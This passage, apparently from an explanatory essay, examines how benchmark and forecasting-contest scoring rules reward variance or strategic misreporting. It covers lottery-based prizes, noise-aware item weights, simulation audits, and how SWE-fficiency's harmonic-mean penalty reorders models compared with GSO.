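*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) also argues for publishing intervals for ranks as well as scores. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) calculates one interval for a model's rank on each task and another for its rank across tasks. Readers can then tell whether a model ranks low because it is consistently weak or because its results vary greatly between tasks.

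Tiers favor noisy entrants because they are harder to rule out, which is the opposite of the bias in lower bounds. Suppose the leader scores 68 with a standard error of 1, and a tier includes everyone whose score is not significantly lower. A policy that scores 62 is excluded with a standard error of 1 but included with a standard error of 4. Giving every entrant the same number of runs reduces this bias, as it does with lower bounds.

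Giving prizes to more entrants makes gambling less attractive, but some of the extra winners will be weak. An organiser who needs a single winner can approve several entrants and draw one of them at random, as Fang and Noe propose. In the contest with eight entrants in "When only the top places count", a single prize goes to a strong entrant 66.7% of the time. If the organiser instead approves the top six and draws one, the winner is strong 66.0% of the time, and weak entrants no longer gain by gambling.

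### Paying by lottery

Forecasting competitions can use a draw more directly, by giving better forecasters a better chance of the prize. One reason to do this is that some entrants optimise for winning. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball games. Landgraf modelled the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish.

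*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of the problem. An event has a true probability of 0.5. Alice forecasts 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is by far the best forecaster, but she can't win, because Bob scores best if the event happens and Charlie scores best if it doesn't. If she forecasts 0 or 1 instead, she wins half the time.

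The lottery that Witkowski and colleagues propose works like this for a single event:

1. Each of *n* forecasters states a probability *y*.
2. When the outcome *x* is known (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), each forecaster gets a score R = 1 − (x − y)², which lies between 0 and 1.
3. Forecaster *i* gets a chance of winning that depends on how this score compares with the average score of the others:

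f_i = 1/n + (1/n) × (R_i − average R of the others).

4. A random draw with these chances picks the winner.

The chances are never negative and always add up to 1. In the example, Alice scores 0.75 whatever happens, while Bob and Charlie average 0.59. Her chance is therefore (1 + 0.75 − 0.59)/3, or 38.7%, while the other two average 30.7%. If she said 1 instead of 0.5, her average score would fall to 0.5 and her chance to 30.3%.

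Honesty is the best policy here because Alice can't affect the other forecasters' scores. Her chance of winning is a fixed amount plus R/n, so she maximises it by maximising her own expected score. If she believes the probability is *p*, that expected score is

1 − p(1 − y)² − (1 − p)y²,

which is highest when y = p. Dividing each score by the total of all the scores would also produce chances that add up to 1, but it would spoil the incentive. The total differs between outcomes, so forecasters would gain by shifting their answers towards the less likely one.

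The draw is necessary because, as Witkowski and colleagues prove, no rule without randomness can make honesty strictly better than every alternative. Such a rule has only finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can state infinitely many probabilities, so some false answers must do as well as the true one.

The main drawback is that the best forecaster often loses. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 wins at most 2% of the time. The organiser could run the lottery on one event chosen at random from many, which keeps forecasters honest even when the events are related, but the 2% limit remains.

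A second version holds a separate draw for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most draws. With enough events, the most accurate forecaster almost certainly wins. Honesty is still optimal, but only if forecasters believe the events are independent. Neither version works with the logarithmic score, because its penalties have no limit.

The number of events needed can be very large. Suppose an organiser wants to be 95% sure of choosing a forecaster whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best among 100. The guarantee Frongillo and colleagues prove for the second version requires about 440,000 events. If everyone were honest anyway, picking the highest total score would need about 1,500. These are upper limits, so fewer events may be enough, but the lottery clearly needs many more than picking the highest score. Over 100 events, a perfect forecaster competing against 99 terrible ones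 expects to win only two draws, while the luckiest of the others will usually win four or more. The Kaggle contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of only 2,278 events.

Frongillo and colleagues therefore suggest a compromise in which each forecaster's chance of winning rises smoothly with their total score. Forecasters may still gain by slightly misreporting their beliefs, but large distortions always reduce their chance of winning. The number of events required then grows with log *n*, as it does when everyone is honest, instead of with *n* log *n*.

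The single-draw lottery would also remove the reward for variance in an AI contest, because an entrant's chance of winning depends linearly on its score. In the ten-entrant example from "When only the top places count", tossing a coin for 0 or 100 won first place half the time, while a guaranteed 50 almost never won. With scores rescaled from 0 to 1, the lottery would give both strategies a 10% chance of winning.

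Sempere and Lawsen point out two practical difficulties with the lottery. If good entrants are only slightly more likely to win than average ones, nobody has much reason to work hard, but if the gap is too large, entrants again have a reason to gamble. Also, if the organiser publishes the scores, an entrant may care more about the reputation from having the highest one than about winning the draw. They suggest keeping the winners anonymous, which would be hard for an AI leaderboard because developers enter largely for publicity.

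### How much a noisy item should count

Most benchmarks give every item the same weight. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, work out what the weights should be if a lab responds by training its model for the benchmark. The best weights are

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹ M w.

The symbols have these meanings:

- *v\** is the list of weights, one for each item.
- *w* lists how much society values an improvement on each item.
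- *M* is a matrix of how easily effort improves the items, including how far work on one also improves another.
- *Σ* is the matrix of variances and covariances of the item scores, for a given amount of effort.
- *r* is how much the lab dislikes risk.

With a single item, *M* and *Σ* become ordinary numbers *x* and *s*. A lab that faces a weight of *v* puts in enough effort to raise its expected score by xv. This improvement is worth wxv to society. The effort costs ½xv², and the risk costs the lab another ½rsv². The benefit minus the two costs is largest when

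v* = xw / (x + rs).

If w = 1, x = 4 and r = 1, an item with a noise variance of 1 should get a weight of 0.8, and one with a variance of 4 should get 0.5. The formula looks like the shrinkage formula in the first section, but here noise lowers the weight because it makes rewards uncertain, which a cautious lab wants to avoid. If the lab doesn't mind risk, r is zero and the noisy item keeps its full weight.

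The formula doesn't protect a benchmark from gambling, because labs in this model can't choose a more variable policy. They choose how much effort to spend on each kind of training, and that effort raises average scores but doesn't change *Σ*.

In an extension of the model, two identical labs compete for a prize that goes to the higher score. Neither lab dislikes risk, but the formula for the weights keeps its shape (apart from a scaling factor). A new number, r̃, replaces *r*, and it can be negative. If effort can improve every item, this happens when

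wᵀΣw < (prize gap)² / π,

where the prize gap is the difference between the winner's and the loser's reward.

Suppose two items have value 1 and ease of improvement 1, but their noise variances are 1 and 4. With a single lab and r = 1, their weights are 0.5 and 0.2, so the noisier item counts 40% as much as the other. With two labs and a prize gap of 1.1, the ratio of the weights is the same. r̃ is negative when the gap is above about 4, and at a gap of 6.2 the noisier item should count 1.5 times as much as the other.

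A large prize makes both labs spend more on the benchmark than the improvement is worth, especially because society uses only the winner's model. Extra noise weakens the link between effort and winning, so the labs spend less. A designer who controls the prize could get the same effect by making it smaller, without making the ranking less reliable.

Haupt and colleagues estimated the inputs to the formula for a set of standard language tests, but they didn't calculate the final weights. To measure noise, they compared eight copies of a small model trained with different random seeds. After they adjusted for difficulty, questions from HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, were about three times as noisy as those from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The model had only 410 million parameters, so the noise could be quite different for current models.

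### Entering artificial policies

A designer can test a finished scoring rule by simulating the contest thousands of times with made-up policies that have the same average ability but different variances. The designer records each policy's average score and how often it comes first. This extends the mean-preserving-spread test in "Checking whether a scoring rule pays for variance" to the whole scoring process, including the selection of runs, rounding, tie-breaking and ranking.

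Sempere and Lawsen did something similar for forecasting tournaments. In one simulation with 100 entrants and 30 questions, a perfect forecaster finished in the top five about 10% of the time, while some less accurate types did so about 15% of the time. In another, with ten yes-or-no questions, the most successful entrants were skilled forecasters who moved their answer to the most uncertain question to 0% or 100%. Equally skilled entrants who answered honestly reached the top five less often than unskilled forecasters.

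Here is a small audit of a rule that gives each entrant three runs and counts the best. All three artificial policies average 60 points. Steady always scores 60, Mixed scores 55 or 65 with equal chance, and Bold scores 45 or 75 with equal chance. Four simulated contests might look like this:

| Contest | Steady | Mixed | Bold | First by best run | First by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, 60, 60 | 65, 55, 55 | 45, 75, 45 | Bold | Steady |
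| 2 | 60, 60, 60 | 55, 65, 65 | 45, 45, 45 | Mixed | Mixed |
| 3 | 60, 60, 60 | 65, 55, 65 | 75, 75, 45 | Bold | Bold |
| 4 | 60, 60, 60 | 55, 55, 55 | 45, 45, 75 | Bold | Steady |

This example is simple enough to calculate exactly. The table compares the rule with three alternatives, and each cell lists Steady, Mixed and Bold in that order:

| Rule | Average score | Share of first places |
|---|---|---|
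| Best of three runs | 60, 63.8, 71.3 | 1.6%, 10.9%, 87.5% |
| Average of three runs | 60, 60, 60 | 25.0%, 27.3%, 47.7% |
| Average minus 1.64 standard errors | 60, 55.9, 47.7 | 76.6%, 10.9%, 12.5% |
| Single-draw lottery on the average | 60, 60, 60 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% |

The best-of-three rule fails because it adds 11 points to Bold's score and puts Bold first in seven contests out of eight. Averaging the runs corrects the scores but not the ranking, since Bold still comes first almost twice as often as Steady. An audit that recorded only average scores would have missed the ranking problem.

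The lower confidence bound favours Steady, as it should if reliability is the aim. But Bold still wins one contest in eight, because three lucky scores of 75 show no variation and so give an estimated standard error of zero. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard error well.

When all three policies are equally good, Bold still comes first most often even with more runs. With 27 runs each, it comes first 45% of the time, because averaging shrinks the luck of Mixed and Bold in the same proportion. More runs help when one policy is better. Steady must be just over 5 points better than the others to come first more often than Bold with three runs, but only about 0.6 points better with 27. An audit should therefore also include a steady policy that is slightly better than the rest, and measure how large its advantage must be before it usually wins.

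Any of these results is a warning sign:

- Policies with equal averages get different average scores, and the intended use doesn't justify the difference.
- The most variable policy comes first much more often than its equals.
- A clearly better steady policy still loses often.
- An entrant that does nothing, or always gives the same answer, beats the null model.
- Developers decide how many runs to make or which ones count.
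- A few tasks determine most of the score.
- A small change to a pass mark, cap or minimum score changes the order.

### When one bad task outweighs hundreds

The last two signs appeared in an audit of benchmarks that ask coding agents to make programs run faster. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the scoring rules of two of them, GSO and SWE-fficiency. Both score the agent's work against an expert's improvement to the same program.

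GSO counts the share of tasks on which the agent's program is correct and at least as fast as the expert's. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup by the expert's to get a ratio SR for each task, and then takes the harmonic mean over all N tasks:

score = N / Σ [1 / max(SR, 0.001)].

GSO's rule can reward variance across tasks, while SWE-fficiency's penalizes it. Suppose one agent has a ratio of 0.9 on every task and another has 0.6 on half the tasks and 1.2 on the rest, so both average 0.9. GSO's rule gives the steady agent 0% and the variable one 50%, while SWE-fficiency's gives them 0.9 and 0.8.

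The harmonic mean can also let one very bad task outweigh hundreds of good ones. SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks. If an agent matches the expert on 497 of them and gets the minimum ratio of 0.001 on the other, its score is

498 / (497 + 1,000) = 0.33.

An agent that manages only 40% of the expert's speedup on every task scores 0.40 and ranks higher.

Real submissions come close to this. Chen and colleagues looked at eight models that appear on both leaderboards and found that the worst ten tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the sum that determines a model's SWE-fficiency score. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task accounted for 33.6%. Without it, the model would have scored 0.34 instead of 0.225.

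The penalty is hard to justify as protection against harm, because a very low ratio can mean that the agent missed a large speedup rather than slowed the program down. SWE-fficiency treats a failed attempt as if the agent had left the program unchanged. The ratio is then 1 divided by the expert's speedup, so the penalty for failure is far larger when the expert made the program 500 times faster than when the expert doubled its speed.

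To see how much this affects the ranking, Chen and colleagues raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5. Six of the eight models changed places:

| Model | GSO rank | SWE-fficiency rank | SWE-fficiency rank with a minimum of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
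| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The official leaderboards rank 9 of the 28 pairs of models differently, and their rank correlation is 0.45. With the higher minimum, the correlation rises to 0.90. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, but much of the disagreement seems to come from the size of the penalty. Chen and colleagues don't recommend 0.5 as the right value, and they note that a harsh penalty for the worst cases suits some users. They advise benchmark developers to publish how much each task contributes to the score.

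Hardware also mattered. Chen and colleagues reran the experts' improvements three times on each of four types of machine. Only 39 of GSO's 102 tasks and 411 of SWE-fficiency's 498 met their benchmark's validity standard every time.

Using ranks instead of raw scores limits how much one task can affect a model's overall result. A model's *mean win rate* is the share of models that it equals or beats on a task, averaged over all tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The calculation assumed that training on a task leads to a perfect score on it. The median was 22 tasks under mean win rate, 13 under the average score and 12 under the median score.

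Under mean win rate, adding or removing one model can change the order of the others, and a lead of 0.1 points on a task counts as much as a lead of 20, so a little luck can decide comparisons between similar models. For these two reasons, HELM, a large collection of language-model tests that originally ranked models by mean win rate, used average scores instead in its 2025 capabilities leaderboard.
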